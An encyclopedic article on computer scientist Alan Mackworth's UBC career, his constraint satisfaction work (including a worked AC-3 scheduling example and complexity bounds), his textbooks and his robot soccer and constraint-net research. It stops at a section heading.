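# Alan Mackworth: career, constraint satisfaction research and leadership of AI societies

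## Who is Alan Mackworth, and what did he build at UBC?

Alan Mackworth is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor emeritus at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, which he joined in 1974. He helped found the study of constraint satisfaction, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), and in the early 1990s his group built what UBC describes as the world's first soccer-playing robots. He has been president of the Canadian AI society, of the organisation that runs the field's main international conference, and of the US-based Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He has also taken part in public debate about trustworthy robots and the regulation of AI.

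A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and rules about which combinations of values are allowed. In Sudoku, each of the 81 squares is a variable, the possible values are the digits 1 to 9, and the rules forbid repeating a digit in any row, column or three-by-three box. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking a rule. Scheduling an airline's flights is a problem of the same form, but with far more variables and messier rules. According to Mackworth's UBC Computer Science page, *Research*, the approach appeals to programmers because they specify what a solution must satisfy and leave the details of finding one to the machine. His 1977 algorithm AC-3, which deletes values that no solution can use, became a standard tool for solving CSPs.

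### Education and appointments

Mackworth earned a bachelor's degree in applied science from the University of Toronto in 1966 and a master's from Harvard in 1967, then returned to Toronto as a lecturer until 1970. He received his doctorate, a D.Phil., from the University of Sussex in 1974. These dates come from his UBC Computer Science profile, *Alan Mackworth*. His Harvard degree was in computer science and psychology, and his Sussex degree was in artificial intelligence (UBC News, 1999). He later helped to start a degree programme that also mixed these subjects.

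Mackworth came to UBC as an assistant professor in 1974. Six faculty members had set up the computer science department in May 1968, according to UBC Computer Science's *Timeline*. Looking back after 25 years, Mackworth told UBC News that there had been much excitement about new ways to study intelligence and perception, and that some of his colleagues already saw the economic value of computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images.

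Mackworth joined the UBC faculty in 1974, according to the department's record, and became an associate professor in 1979 and a full professor in 1984. The Canadian AI society's award notice, CAIAC's *Dr. Alan Mackworth*, wrongly says he has been on the faculty "since 1984". A 2010 notice, UBC News' *Computer science prof receives lifetime achievement award*, makes the same mistake in nearly the same words, so one was probably copied from the other. UBC honoured him in 1999 for 25 years of service, which also points to a 1974 start.

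On 1 July 2000 he became acting head of the department, and in 2001 he took up a Canada Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence, a research professorship that the federal government funds to help Canadian universities attract and keep strong researchers. His chair ended in 2014, according to the Online Books Page's *Alan K. Mackworth*, which quotes Wikipedia.

Mackworth has continued to work since retiring. IEEE Vancouver, the local section of the engineers' institute, credits him with more than 140 papers and describes him as a consultant, writer and lecturer in its *Speaker Information*. In 2023 he was also serving on the council and finance committee of UBC's college for emeritus staff, according to UBC Computer Science's *Dr. Alan Mackworth recognized for his landmark contributions to AI* (2023).

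### The Laboratory for Computational Intelligence

Mackworth was the founding director of UBC's Laboratory for Computational Intelligence (LCI). *The Laboratory for Computational Vision*, an April 1983 technical report by Havens, Mackworth and Woodham, described the lab under its original, narrower name. Bill Havens had finished his doctorate under Mackworth in 1978, with a thesis on how machines recognise things. Robert Woodham held a joint post in computer science and forestry, which helps to explain why so many of the early students worked on satellite images.

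UBC's Laboratory for Computational Intelligence (LCI) traces its work back to 1981, but the department's timeline dates its opening to 31 January 1991. *Computational Architectures for Responsive Vision* (Little, Barman and colleagues, 1991) still had the old name, "Laboratory for Computational Vision", on its title page that November. Most likely, one group has existed since 1981 and changed its name around 1991. The lab's list of former members, *Alumni*, is consistent with this, since it lists Dan Razzell as systems manager "for LCI" from 1986, five years before the opening.

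The new name matched a wider programme. The UBC Laboratory for Computational Intelligence's *About the LCI* describes work in vision, logical reasoning and robot control. The vision researchers wanted systems that could recognise known three-dimensional objects, steer mobile robots, and read aerial and satellite images for managing natural resources. Processing images quickly enough was a large part of the difficulty. The Vision Engine, which Little and colleagues described in 1991, passed images through a pipeline of special processors and then to a set of smaller ones working in parallel, so that a system could respond to a scene as it changed. The reasoning researchers studied how a program can plan or diagnose a fault when its information is uncertain or incomplete. Mackworth's own research was increasingly in robot control, where constraints were used to specify what a robot should do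 and then to check that its controller would do it. The robot soccer players came out of a project called Dynamo, which used several radio-controlled vehicles at once to study cooperation and competition.

Several well-known researchers passed through the lab. Its alumni list includes theses supervised by Raymond Reiter (logic), David Lowe and James Little (vision), Dinesh Pai (robotics and simulation) and, later, Nando de Freitas (machine learning). Craig Boutilier was on the lab's faculty from 1991 to 1999. Mackworth wrote papers with many of his colleagues, including a 1990 article with Reiter that treated interpreting an image as a problem in logic. In 1999 he was working with a team of eight researchers on robots that act on what their sensors detect. The lab's home page later listed 14 faculty members.

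That home page also defines AI as the study of the design of intelligent agents, an idea that connects the rest of his UBC work. An agent is anything that acts in an environment, such as a mobile robot, a web crawler, a medical diagnosis system or a video game character. An intelligent agent acts appropriately to satisfy its goals. To do that, it must repeatedly perceive its surroundings, decide on an action and carry it out, and it should improve with practice. By this definition, researchers in vision, logic and robot control are all working on parts of one design problem, which is a fair reason to house them in one laboratory.

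### Cognitive Systems and CAIDA

Mackworth also helped create two UBC institutions that extend well beyond his department. One is the Cognitive Systems Program, which teaches undergraduates about intelligence in people and machines. IEEE Vancouver calls him a co-founder of the programme, while *Alan Mackworth*, an awards page from Canada's association of computer science departments, CS-Can|Info-Can, says he "developed or co-developed" it. According to the UBC Cognitive Systems Program, its four main supporting departments are computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology, and it offers three degrees through the Faculty of Arts and two through the Faculty of Science. For example, a psychology student can specialise in cognition and the brain, and a computer science student in computational intelligence and design, while both study the theory that connects the two subjects.

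The other is CAIDA, the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Decision-making and Action. CAIDA's *Dr. Alan Mackworth Wins the CS/CAN Lifetime Achievement Award* (2023) names him as its founding director. CAIDA is much larger than the LCI and is organised differently, bringing together researchers who keep their posts elsewhere in the university. It describes itself as UBC's main AI research organisation, with more than 100 professors from 30 departments, schools and institutes (27 in an earlier version of its home page). Its researchers study AI that uses machine learning and automated reasoning to make decisions and act on them. CAIDA belongs to the university's Institute for Computing, Information and Cognitive Systems, which Mackworth had also helped to develop.

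### The textbooks with David Poole

Mackworth's longest teaching partnership has been with David Poole, a UBC colleague who works on reasoning under uncertainty. Before they wrote books together, both had worked on the same UBC course on symbolic computing. Mackworth and Reiter wrote its 1980 lecture notes, and by 1990 Poole was teaching it along with the AI course.

Their first book, *Computational Intelligence: A Logical Approach*, was published by Oxford University Press in 1998. They wrote it with Randy Goebel, who had taken his doctorate at UBC under Reiter in 1985. In their preface, Poole, Mackworth and Goebel reject what they call the usual approach of "surveying and cataloging" applications of AI. They start instead from an agent and the language in which it represents what it knows, and they make that language more powerful as the book goes on. Complete programs in Prolog, a language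 that treats computation as proof in a simple logic, accompany the theory. They acknowledge in the preface that this approach meant leaving out the details of computer vision and low-level robot control, on which Mackworth had spent much of his career. The cover shows a Platonic Beast, a symmetrical robot with four interchangeable limbs, of a kind that the LCI was developing.

The second book, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, is by Poole and Mackworth alone. Cambridge University Press published it in 2010, with new editions in 2017 and 2023. It keeps the agent at the centre. In a 2006 paper, the two men had proposed that agents differ along several "dimensions of complexity", such as whether the agent knows the state of the world for certain, whether there are other agents with plans of their own, and how far ahead it has to look. *Overview of the Book*, from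 the first edition, shows how these dimensions set the order of the chapters. An early chapter covers the simplest case, a single agent that has a goal to reach, faces no uncertainty and treats each state of the world as a separate item. For example, a delivery robot with a perfect map only has to find a path through a graph, in which the points are states and the lines between them are actions. The next chapter lets the agent describe a state by its features instead, and introduces CSPs. Later chapters add uncertainty, learning and other agents.

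So a student meets each technique as the solution to a problem that the simpler agent couldn't handle. A book organised by application can't easily do this, because a vision problem and a language problem may need the same method, and the reader would have no way of knowing it. But someone who wants to know how a particular kind of product works has to find the explanation across several chapters.

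The framework has needed little change as the field has moved. The preface to the first edition defines AI as the study of the design of intelligent computational agents, and the preface to the third defines it as the study of intelligent computational agents. The content has changed a good deal more. In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) added chapters on deep learning, causality and social impact, and put a section on social effects into every chapter. The deep learning chapter includes generative AI, and the social impact chapter covers ethics and regulation. Poole and Mackworth still open with agents in the world and cover reasoning and planning under certainty before learning and uncertainty.

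Cambridge allows the complete text of the book to be read free online under a Creative Commons licence, which lets readers copy and share it with credit but not sell or alter it. CS-Can|Info-Can reports about 219,000 unique users from over 200 countries in 2021. Some of them may have looked up one definition and left, so the figure can't be compared with sales or course enrolments. Still, it is a very large audience for an academic textbook, and the printed version alone would probably not have reached so many people in a year.

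To go with the books, Mackworth and Poole began a software project at the LCI in 1999 called CIspace, later AIspace. It is a set of small browser programs that let students watch an AI algorithm work one step at a time. One tool searches a graph. Another takes a CSP and applies a general form of arc consistency, the condition that every remaining value of a variable is compatible with some value of each variable it shares a constraint with. Mackworth had long been interested in showing programs at work. The earliest thesis under his supervision on the LCI's alumni list, by M. Dionne in 1975, was about a system for animating LISP programs, and in 1979 and 1988 other students he supervised wrote theses on automated tutors for LISP and Prolog.

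When the team took up the question, it was unclear whether such animations help people learn. Amershi, Arksey and colleagues (2005), in *Fostering Student Learning and Motivation*, noted that earlier results on visualisation tools were mixed and that researchers had often failed to ask students directly what they preferred or what motivated them. CIspace had nine tools by then. Knoll, Kisyński and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Tools for Learning Artificial Intelligence*, report formal laboratory user studies, field evaluations, and years of use in courses at UBC and elsewhere. When they surveyed students on how effective, usable and enjoyable the tools were, the average was 3.8 out of 5, which *AISpace2*, a 2020 paper on a successor, called desirable but open to improvement. This is decent evidence that students liked the tools, but weaker evidence that they learned more from them.

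The original tools were Java applets, which web browsers no longer support. Their successor, AISpace2, moved the demonstrations into notebooks that combine text, Python code and pictures. Its developers no longer maintain it either, and they direct visitors to AIPython, the collection of runnable code that now accompanies the textbook.

### Students and companies

Mackworth supervised or co-supervised 44 graduate students. The LCI's alumni list, which stops in 2005, has thirty theses under his name, eight of them doctoral, and their topics follow his own interests fairly closely. In the 1970s and 1980s his students wrote about satellite images, line drawings and the representation of shape. Ying Zhang's 1994 doctorate laid the foundation for the formal model of robots that she and Mackworth developed as equal partners, and Michael Sahota finished a master's thesis on soccer-playing robots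 the same year. Sanja Rogic's 2000 thesis, one of the outliers, was on programs that find genes in mammalian DNA, and it led to several joint papers in bioinformatics.

Two companies also trace part of their origins to this research. Point Grey Research, a UBC spin-off, designed and sold digital cameras and stereo vision systems for robots. A stereo system works out how far away things are by comparing the views from two or more cameras. The publication list kept by UBC Computer Science includes a 1997 paper by Mackworth and seven co-authors on Spinoza, a mobile robot that found its way by stereo vision. Mackworth writes on his research page that his work, "in collaboration with others", contributed to the company's formation, whereas CS-Can|Info-Can writes that his research led to it. His version is safer, because many people in the lab were working on stereo. The company had about 60 employees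 when he wrote that page, and it later became part of FLIR Systems.

Braze Mobility makes sensors that help wheelchair users get around. Mackworth contributed to its formation through a smart wheelchair that his team developed with researchers elsewhere in Canada, mainly for older people with cognitive impairments. CS-Can|Info-Can describes the wheelchair as "leading to the formation" of the company, while UBC Computer Science says the work led to it "in part".

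## What did he contribute to constraint satisfaction?

Mackworth came to constraint satisfaction through computer vision. Around 1970, several researchers were writing programs to work out a three-dimensional scene from a line drawing of solid blocks. Each line, taken on its own, could depict a convex edge (like the near edge of a box), a concave edge (like the join between a wall and a floor), or an edge where one surface hides what lies behind it. David Huffman and Max Clowes had listed the edges that can meet at each type of corner. They combined these lists with the rule that a line must depict the same kind of edge at both ends.

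Mackworth programmed this method in 1970 and found that standard search techniques couldn't handle the number of combinations. He and Eugene Freuder, his main collaborator on constraints, recall this in *The complexity of constraint satisfaction revisited* (Mackworth and Freuder, 1993). Huffman and Clowes allowed four labels for each line (a hiding edge can face either way), so a drawing with 20 lines has about a trillion possible labellings.

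### From line drawings to sketch maps

During his doctorate at Sussex, Mackworth wrote POLY, a program described in *Interpreting Pictures of Polyhedral Scenes* (1973) that used geometry instead of a list of corners. POLY represented the slope of each surface as a point on a plane. Points further from the centre represented surfaces that tilted more steeply away from the picture. If two surfaces meet at an edge, the line through their two points must be perpendicular to the line that depicts the edge. POLY first looked for an interpretation in which surfaces met at every line, then allowed one exception, then two, and so on. The order of the points along each perpendicular showed whether the edge was convex or concave.

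POLY applied a stricter test than Clowes's program. For example, it rejected a drawing of a notched, skewed pyramid, which Clowes's program accepted even though no flat-sided solid could look like that. POLY could also derive the corner types that Clowes had worked out by hand. But it still searched by trial and error, and its running time grew almost exponentially when few of the surfaces in a drawing met.

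David Waltz, a doctoral student at MIT who shared an office with Freuder, had meanwhile found a much better way to search. His program listed every possible corner for each junction in the drawing, then crossed out any corner that no corner at a neighbouring junction could match. Each deletion could rule out further corners at neighbouring junctions, so the deletions spread through the drawing and often left little to search. In his 1973 paper, Mackworth called this change to the search ingenious, but argued that Waltz's treatment of light and shadow would have a firmer basis if the program represented the slope of each surface, as POLY did.

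Waltz's filtering isn't limited to pictures of blocks, and Mackworth later applied it to sketch maps. His program MAPSEE, described in *On Reading Sketch Maps* (1977), interpreted maps drawn freehand on an electronic tablet. Its variables were the lines and the blank regions between them. A line could be a road, a river flowing in either direction, a mountain, a bridge or a shore, and a region could be land, lake or sea. The constraints came from local clues. For example, a line that ends without meeting another line can't be a shore, and the region around its end must be land.

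The sample map showed an island with two towns, a road, a bridge and a river. MAPSEE found a single interpretation for everything except the water around the island, which could have been the sea or a very large lake. It did this even though its first pass had split the land into four pieces and missed two small regions in the river delta. One map is weak evidence of how well the program would work in general, and Mackworth called it only an "existence proof".

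### *Consistency in Networks of Relations*

MAPSEE used a general method that Mackworth had already described in a July 1975 UBC report and then published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as *Consistency in Networks of Relations* (1977). He treated the task that such programs share as a CSP, without reference to pictures. He drew the CSP as a network, with a node for each variable and a link between two nodes for each rule about those two variables.

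The usual way to solve such a problem was backtracking. A backtracking program gives the variables values one at a time and checks each rule as soon as it can. When it gets stuck, it returns to the most recent variable that still has an untried value. This is much better than testing every complete combination, because one early failure eliminates all the combinations that begin the same way. But the program keeps no record of why it failed, so it can run into the same failure repeatedly, a problem researchers called "thrashing".

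Mackworth illustrated it with five variables whose values are letters, and rules that require one letter to come before another in the alphabet. The second variable can never be *a*, because the third has to come before it and no letter does. Backtracking discovers this while the first variable is *a*, again when it is *b*, and again when it is *c*. In larger problems, it may also work through many irrelevant variables before each rediscovery. Mackworth argued that reordering the variables wouldn't cure this. It is better to remove the impossible values before the search begins, and he distinguished three levels at which a program can do so:

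- **Node consistency** concerns one variable. Every remaining value must satisfy the rules that apply to that variable alone. If a meeting can't start at noon, noon comes off its list.
- **Arc consistency** concerns two linked variables. Every remaining value of one must be compatible with some remaining value of the other. In the alphabet example, this removes *a* from the second variable once and for all.
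- **Path consistency** concerns a pair of values and the variables between them. If a rule allows two values together, there must also be values for all the variables along any path between them that satisfy the rules on that path.

Path consistency can find conflicts that arc consistency misses. Suppose the task is to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard, one in each column, so that none attacks another. A queen in row 3 of column 2 doesn't attack a queen in row 1 of column 5. But together they attack every square in column 1, so no solution contains both. A path consistency algorithm deletes that pair while leaving each position available on its own. Path consistency takes more memory than arc consistency because the program has to store the permitted pairs as well as the permitted values.

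### AC-3, step by step

Mackworth's best-known algorithm, AC-3, makes a network arc consistent. It treats each link between two variables, A and B, as two arcs, one in each direction, because checking A's values against B's is a different check from checking B's against A's.

1. Make every variable node consistent, and put all the arcs in a queue.
2. Take any arc from the queue, say the arc from K to M. Delete each value of K that is incompatible with every remaining value of M.
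3. If K lost a value, return to the queue the arcs that lead to K from its other neighbours, unless they are already waiting there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

The arcs in step 3 have to return because a neighbour's value may have depended on the value just deleted from K. The arc from M to K doesn't need to return, because the deleted value had no partner in M and so none of M's values depended on it.

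This selective rechecking is the main improvement on the simplest algorithm, AC-1, which rechecks every arc after any change. Mackworth's version of Waltz's procedure, which he called AC-2, brings in the variables one at a time. He showed that it is essentially AC-3 with a particular queue order.

*Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution* (Mackworth, 2009) gives a small scheduling problem that arc consistency solves completely. Five one-hour meetings must start at one, two, three or four o'clock. Meetings A, D and E can start at any of these times, B can't start at three, and C can't start at two. E must come before all the others, and C before D. A and D must be at the same time, and B must be at a different time from A, C and D. There are 576 ways to assign the times. Nine rules apply to pairs of meetings, so AC-3 begins with 18 arcs. It can make its deletions in the following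 order.

| Step | Arc | Rule | Deleted | Times left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to E | E before A | A = 1 | A: 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | B to E | E before B | B = 1 | B: 2, 4 |
| 3 | C to E | E before C | C = 1 | C: 3, 4 |
| 4 | D to E | E before D | D = 1 | D: 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | E to A | E before A | E = 4 | E: 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | C to D | C before D | C = 4 | C: 3 |
| 7 | D to C | C before D | D = 2, D = 3 | D: 4 |
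| 8 | A to D | A same as D | A = 2, A = 3 | A: 4 |
| 9 | B to A | B differs from A | B = 4 | B: 2 |
| 10 | E to B | E before B | E = 2, E = 3 | E: 1 |

Only A = 4, B = 2, C = 3, D = 4 and E = 1 remain. Some arcs return to the queue during the run. For instance, when step 5 removes four o'clock from E, the arcs from B, C and D to E go back in case one of those meetings depended on that time, but none did. Checking the 13 arcs left after step 10 leads to no more deletions, so the run takes 23 revisions. A different order might take more or fewer, but it would end with the same times. The AIspace tool for CSPs animated this example, and its design drew on a film Waltz made in the early 1970s to show his own filter at work.

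### Why search is still necessary

AC-3 doesn't reduce most problems to a single solution. Without the rule that C comes before D, it stops with two or three possible times for each meeting. Seven schedules are then valid, and the algorithm doesn't determine which one to use.

It also keeps a time that appears in none of the seven. E can apparently start at three, because each of the other meetings could start at four. But A and B would then both have to start at four, and they aren't allowed to coincide. Arc consistency misses this because it checks only two meetings at a time. Path consistency would catch it, but misses some larger conflicts.

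A program usually must alternate between pruning and guessing. It picks a value for one variable, or splits a variable's values into two groups, and then prunes each smaller problem. MAPSEE was designed to split a variable's values roughly in half whenever more than one variable remained undecided, although the sample map never required it. *Arc and Path Consistency Revisited* (Mohr and Henderson, 1986) likewise describes consistency algorithms as a filtering step before the search that doesn't usually produce a solution on its own.

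### The running-time proof with Eugene Freuder

At first, nobody knew how long this pruning could take. Waltz had reported that his program's running time was roughly proportional to the number of lines in the drawing, but he gave only six measurements, and John Gaschnig, another early constraint researcher, doubted the pattern. In the 1977 paper, Mackworth suspected that the pattern depended on the T-junctions in block drawings, which form where one block partly hides another and stop deletions from spreading between the two.

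A referee had suggested that the paper should analyse running times more fully, and the journal's editor, Bernard Meltzer, proposed leaving that for a sequel. Mackworth and Freuder independently found the answer in 1981. They learned of the coincidence through Raimund Seidel, a student in Mackworth's graduate course, and decided to publish together. *The Complexity of Some Polynomial Network Consistency Algorithms for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Mackworth and Freuder, 1985) proved that the time needed for arc consistency grows at most in proportion to the number of constraints.

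In the bounds below, *n* is the number of variables, *e* is the number of constraints between pairs of variables, and *d* is the number of possible values for each variable. O(*ed*³) means that the worst-case time grows no faster than *e* times the cube of *d*.

| Method | Worst-case time |
|---|---|
| AC-1, which rechecks every arc after a change | O(*ned*³) |
| AC-3, which rechecks only the arcs a change might affect | O(*ed*³) |
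| PC-1, Montanari's path consistency algorithm | O(*n*⁵*d*⁵) |
| PC-2, Mackworth's path consistency algorithm | O(*n*³*d*⁵) |
| Backtracking | O(*ed*ⁿ) |

In a 1982 report with the same title as the journal article, Mackworth and Freuder limit the work AC-3 can do by counting how often an arc can enter the queue. The queue starts with 2*e* arcs. An arc returns only when the variable it leads to loses a value, which can happen at most *d* times, so at most *d*(2*e* − *n*) entries are added. Each revision compares at most *d*² pairs of values. Multiplying the maximum number of revisions by *d*² gives a limit on comparisons that grows as *ed*³. For the five meetings, the limit is 70 revisions, and the run above took 23.

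This also settled why the running time of Waltz's program grew in proportion to the size of the drawing. The constraints in a block drawing form a network that can be laid out on a flat page without any links crossing, and in such a network the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. This explanation holds whatever happens at T-junctions. In the 1982 report, Mackworth and Freuder describe Mackworth's earlier speculations on the subject as "not valid".

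Mohr and Henderson's algorithm, AC-4, later reduced the bound to O(*ed*²), which is the best possible in general. Mackworth and Freuder wrote that they regretted missing it, since they had been "only a factor of *d* away".

The general problem is still hard. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match is a CSP, and it belongs to a class of problems, called NP-complete, that no known method solves quickly in every case. Arc consistency doesn't help at the start, because whatever colour one region has, its neighbour can take either of the other two, so there is nothing to delete. A fast algorithm can therefore confirm that each pair of neighbours can be coloured without showing whether the whole map can be.

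But pruning is still worthwhile. It is enough for some problems, such as those whose network is a tree, meaning that its links never form a loop. Once a program has made such a network arc consistent, it can assign the values one by one without backtracking. Even modest pruning can also greatly shorten a search. If 20 variables have four possible values each and pruning removes two of each variable's values, the number of combinations falls by a factor of about a million.

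The proof also meant that designers of programming languages could build in arc consistency, knowing that it would finish in a reasonable time. According to Mackworth and Freuder, the language CHIP was the first to take full advantage of this. In 2009, Mackworth described constraint programming as a field with its own journals and conferences, and industrial uses in logistics, planning and scheduling.

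### Credit and recognition

In the 1977 paper, Mackworth credited the basic rule for deleting impossible values to Richard Fikes, who had published it in 1970 in an account of his problem-solving program REF-ARF. Waltz showed how deletions could spread efficiently through a network. Ugo Montanari published a mathematical theory of constraint networks in 1974, along with the first path consistency algorithm. Freuder then extended consistency from pairs and triples of variables to groups of any size, and identified conditions under which a program can find a solution without backtracking.

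Mackworth recognised that these people were working on versions of the same problem. He put their methods into one framework, distinguished the three levels of consistency, and supplied AC-3 and PC-2. UBC Computer Science's *Alan Mackworth Wins 2013 AIJ Classic Paper Award* (2013) credits the paper with helping to establish constraint programming and guide its research. Its influence on research is easy to accept, but credit for establishing the field should be shared, above all with Montanari, whose formal treatment came three years earlier.

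In 1993, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* honoured *Consistency in Networks of Relations* (1977) as one of the fifty most cited papers in its history, and Mackworth and Freuder's 1985 paper as one of the thirty most cited. The Association for Constraint Programming gave Mackworth a Research Excellence Award in 2009, which UBC News linked to the same two papers (*computer science professor receives research award*, 2009). In 2013, *Artificial Intelligence* gave the 1977 paper its Classic Paper Award, which is for papers at least 15 years old that have had exceptional significance and impact.

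## How did he move from puzzles to robots, and can such robots be trusted?

In his 2007 presidential address to the AAAI, published in 2009, Mackworth used Sudoku as an example of the world that early AI researchers had assumed, and soccer as an example of the world that robots face. A program that solves Sudoku can work out every move before it writes anything down, because the grid doesn't change in the meantime and nobody else is filling in squares.

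| | Sudoku | Soccer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One | 23, counting the referee |
| Other agents' aims | None | Teammates cooperate and opponents compete |
| Information | The whole grid is visible | A player sees only what is visible from its position |
| Chance | None | Nobody can predict exactly where a kicked ball will go |
| Time | The puzzle waits | Play goes on while a player decides |
| Plan | One complete plan is enough | A player has to replan after almost every action |

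By this comparison, chess is much closer to Sudoku. It adds a second agent, but both players still see the whole board and the result of every move is certain. Mackworth admired the programs that beat the world champion, but he thought chess no longer pushed AI research in new directions.

### What he rejected and what he kept

Mackworth called the older approach "Good Old-Fashioned AI and Robotics", adapting a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland. Such a robot had three parts. The first turned camera images into a model of the world, the second worked out a plan from the model, and the third carried out the plan.

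Researchers seldom stated the assumptions behind this design, so Mackworth (1993) listed them in *On Seeing Robots* and called them the "Omniscient Fortune Teller Assumptions". They are that the robot's beliefs are true, definite and complete; that the world changes only when the robot changes it; that there are no other agents; and that actions happen one at a time, each with one predictable result. A robot in such a world could look once and then carry out its plan without looking again.

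He admitted that this was a caricature. The early planning programs were a real advance, and robots built this way worked in factories, where an arm knows exactly where each part will be. But soccer violates nearly every assumption on the list. A soccer robot has to pursue its own goals while reacting immediately to unexpected events.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had already criticised the three-part design and built robots from layers of simple behaviours that responded directly to their surroundings. Mackworth agreed with the criticism but didn't think it followed that robots should do without reasoning or an internal picture of the world. Many other researchers compromised by putting a planning program on top of a conventional motor controller. Mackworth's group did this with its first soccer-playing robots and regretted it, because the system became unstable whenever the students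 added a behaviour, debugging took many hours, and nobody could prove anything about what the robots would do.

The problem, he argued, was that the two halves computed differently. A planner takes all its inputs at the start and returns an answer, while a motor controller receives inputs continuously and must keep responding. Constraints could describe both. A thermostat acts to satisfy a constraint on temperature, much as a Sudoku program searches for digits that satisfy its constraints. So he kept constraint satisfaction but dropped the assumption that the problem stays the same while it is being solved.

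### The Dynamo experiments

The Dynamo project's first soccer experiments ran from 1992 to 1994 and began with two one-tenth-scale toy monster trucks. The group named them Zeno, after the Greek philosopher who argued that motion is an illusion, and Heraclitus, after the one who held that everything is always changing. A colour camera on the ceiling recognised each truck by the coloured circles on its roof. The trucks steered like ordinary cars and couldn't turn on the spot, so even reaching the ball took planning, and the ball and the opponent kept moving while the computer planned.

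The trucks were too big for the laboratory, and the head of department wouldn't provide a larger one. The group switched to 1/24-scale model Porsches, which it called Dynamites, playing with a squash ball on a pitch the size of a table-tennis table. The cars carried no computers. Programs on nearby processors controlled each car separately by radio, and the cars shared only the camera system. Barman, Kingdon and colleagues explained in *Dynamo* that fluorescent paint made the markers so easy to detect that the system almost never misclassified a point in the image. It located every object 60 times a second, to within about a millimetre.

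Planning and control ran more slowly, at 15 to 30 cycles a second. The cars reached 1 metre per second, and at that speed they travelled three to seven centimetres between decisions and could cross the pitch in under three seconds.

In the first one-on-one games, each car alternated between attacking and keeping goal. Michael Sahota then wrote a controller in which behaviours such as "shoot" and "defend goal" each proposed an action and bid according to how well it suited the moment. The highest bid won, and a faster part of the program carried out the action while the bidding continued. Sahota and Mackworth (1994), in *Can Situated Robots Play Soccer?*, tested the controller in a tournament against simpler versions of itself. The scores showed that it was important for a robot to change its aims as the game changed.

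Mackworth later recalled that the group had also developed two-a-side soccer. It can't have worked very well, because Sahota and Mackworth wrote in 1994 that their controller played adequately only one against one. In 1996 Mackworth told UBC News, in *UBC robots hold key to a safer future*, that the cars looked "a bit stupid" and kept getting in each other's way. The overhead camera also made the task much easier than real soccer, since it gave every car an almost perfect view of the whole pitch. Sahota and Mackworth called this a significant limitation and said a new set of robots would need onboard sensors.

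### Was he first, and did he found RoboCup?

RoboCup is the international robot soccer competition, whose organisers aim for robots to beat the human world champions by 2050. In its own history, RoboCup credits Mackworth with being the first to mention robots playing soccer, at a conference in 1992.

His claim to the first robot soccer players is also good, though it comes mainly from UBC. Down To Earth's *Robots in the playground* (1994) describes the nearest rival, a contest in Osaka. The contest was in its second year in September 1994, so it must have begun in 1993, when the UBC cars were already playing one-on-one games. Its robots dribbled a ball around obstacles and shot at a goal, which is closer to a skills test than a match. RoboCup also mentions early soccer robots developed independently at Osaka University and Carnegie Mellon. The UBC cars were probably the first robots to play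 each other at soccer, but it is less safe to call them the first soccer robots.

The title "founding father of RoboCup" is harder to defend. The University of British Columbia's *Robot Soccer* (2013), a page on Mackworth's own website, states that RoboCup has honoured him with it, and the Royal Society of Canada repeats this. RoboCup's history doesn't use the title and describes the Japanese initiative as independent. Mackworth remembered it differently, saying in his address that Hiroaki Kitano and his colleagues had seen UBC's work and liked it.

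The dates are consistent with both accounts. Mackworth spoke in Vancouver in May 1992, and the Japanese researchers held a workshop on grand challenges for AI in Tokyo that October. According to an older version of the history, on the website of Sony's computer science laboratory, RoboCup began serious discussion of soccer only in June 1993. That month Minoru Asada, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Kitano decided to launch a Japanese robot league. According to UBC Computer Science's publication list, the Dynamo team presented its robots in Tokyo in July, while researchers abroad were asking the Japanese to make the league international. So Kitano's group may well have had the idea independently and learned of UBC's robots soon afterwards.

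The Japanese researchers did most of the work of founding RoboCup. They studied whether a competition was feasible, drafted the rules, developed a soccer simulator and organised the first tournament, which drew more than 40 teams to Nagoya in 1997. UBC entered the simulation league. *Using Reactive Deliberation for Real-Time Control of Soccer-Playing Robots* describes its controller, which Yu Zhang (not Ying Zhang) and Mackworth based on Sahota's design. In *The dynamo project*, Mackworth (2012) called his own experiments "precursors" to RoboCup, which fits the evidence better than the title of founder does.

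### Constraint nets and moving targets

While Sahota was getting the cars to play, Ying Zhang and Mackworth were working on a theory that would let a designer prove what a robot would do. Mackworth and Zhang, in *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*, gave an overview of it in 2003. It has three parts:

- **A language for modelling the robot.** A constraint net consists of variables whose values change over time, and functions that compute some of them from others. An output can depend only on inputs that have already arrived. The designer models the robot's body, its controller and its environment as three separate nets and then connects them.
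- **A language for specifying behaviour.** The designer states what the robot should do over time, such as "always eventually return to the charger", in a formal logic or as a kind of state diagram called a timed ∀-automaton.
- **Methods of verification.** These test whether the connected model must behave as specified. One is model checking, a systematic search through the model's possible behaviours. Another, which Aleksandr Liapunov developed for studying stability, is to find a quantity that keeps shrinking until the system reaches its target.

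Zhang and Mackworth had to define what it means for a moving system to satisfy a constraint. A finished Sudoku grid either obeys the rules or doesn't, but a robot running towards a ball hasn't failed just because its foot hasn't reached it yet. In their definition, the robot and its environment satisfy a constraint if the states that meet it are an attractor, meaning the system approaches those states and stays close to them. The system may also leave them, as long as it always returns soon enough.

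Suppose a robot's foot moves towards a ball at a speed, in centimetres per second, equal to twice the remaining gap in centimetres. If the ball is still and 30 centimetres away, the gap falls to about 4 centimetres after one second and half a centimetre after two. The square of the gap shrinks whenever it isn't zero, which proves that the foot approaches the ball from any starting distance. But if the ball is rolling away at 50 centimetres per second, the gap settles at 25 centimetres. Whether the controller satisfies the constraint therefore depends on its environment. Adding the ball's speed to the foot's speed solves the problem, because the foot then allows for the ball's motion.

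This is why the environment needs its own model, and why the older kind of CSP fits into the theory as the special case in which nothing moves and the process comes to rest at a solution. By 1993, Zhang and Mackworth had used constraint nets to design and verify an elevator system, a robot that escaped from mazes and a two-handed robot that assembled objects.

### The robot that kicked a ball

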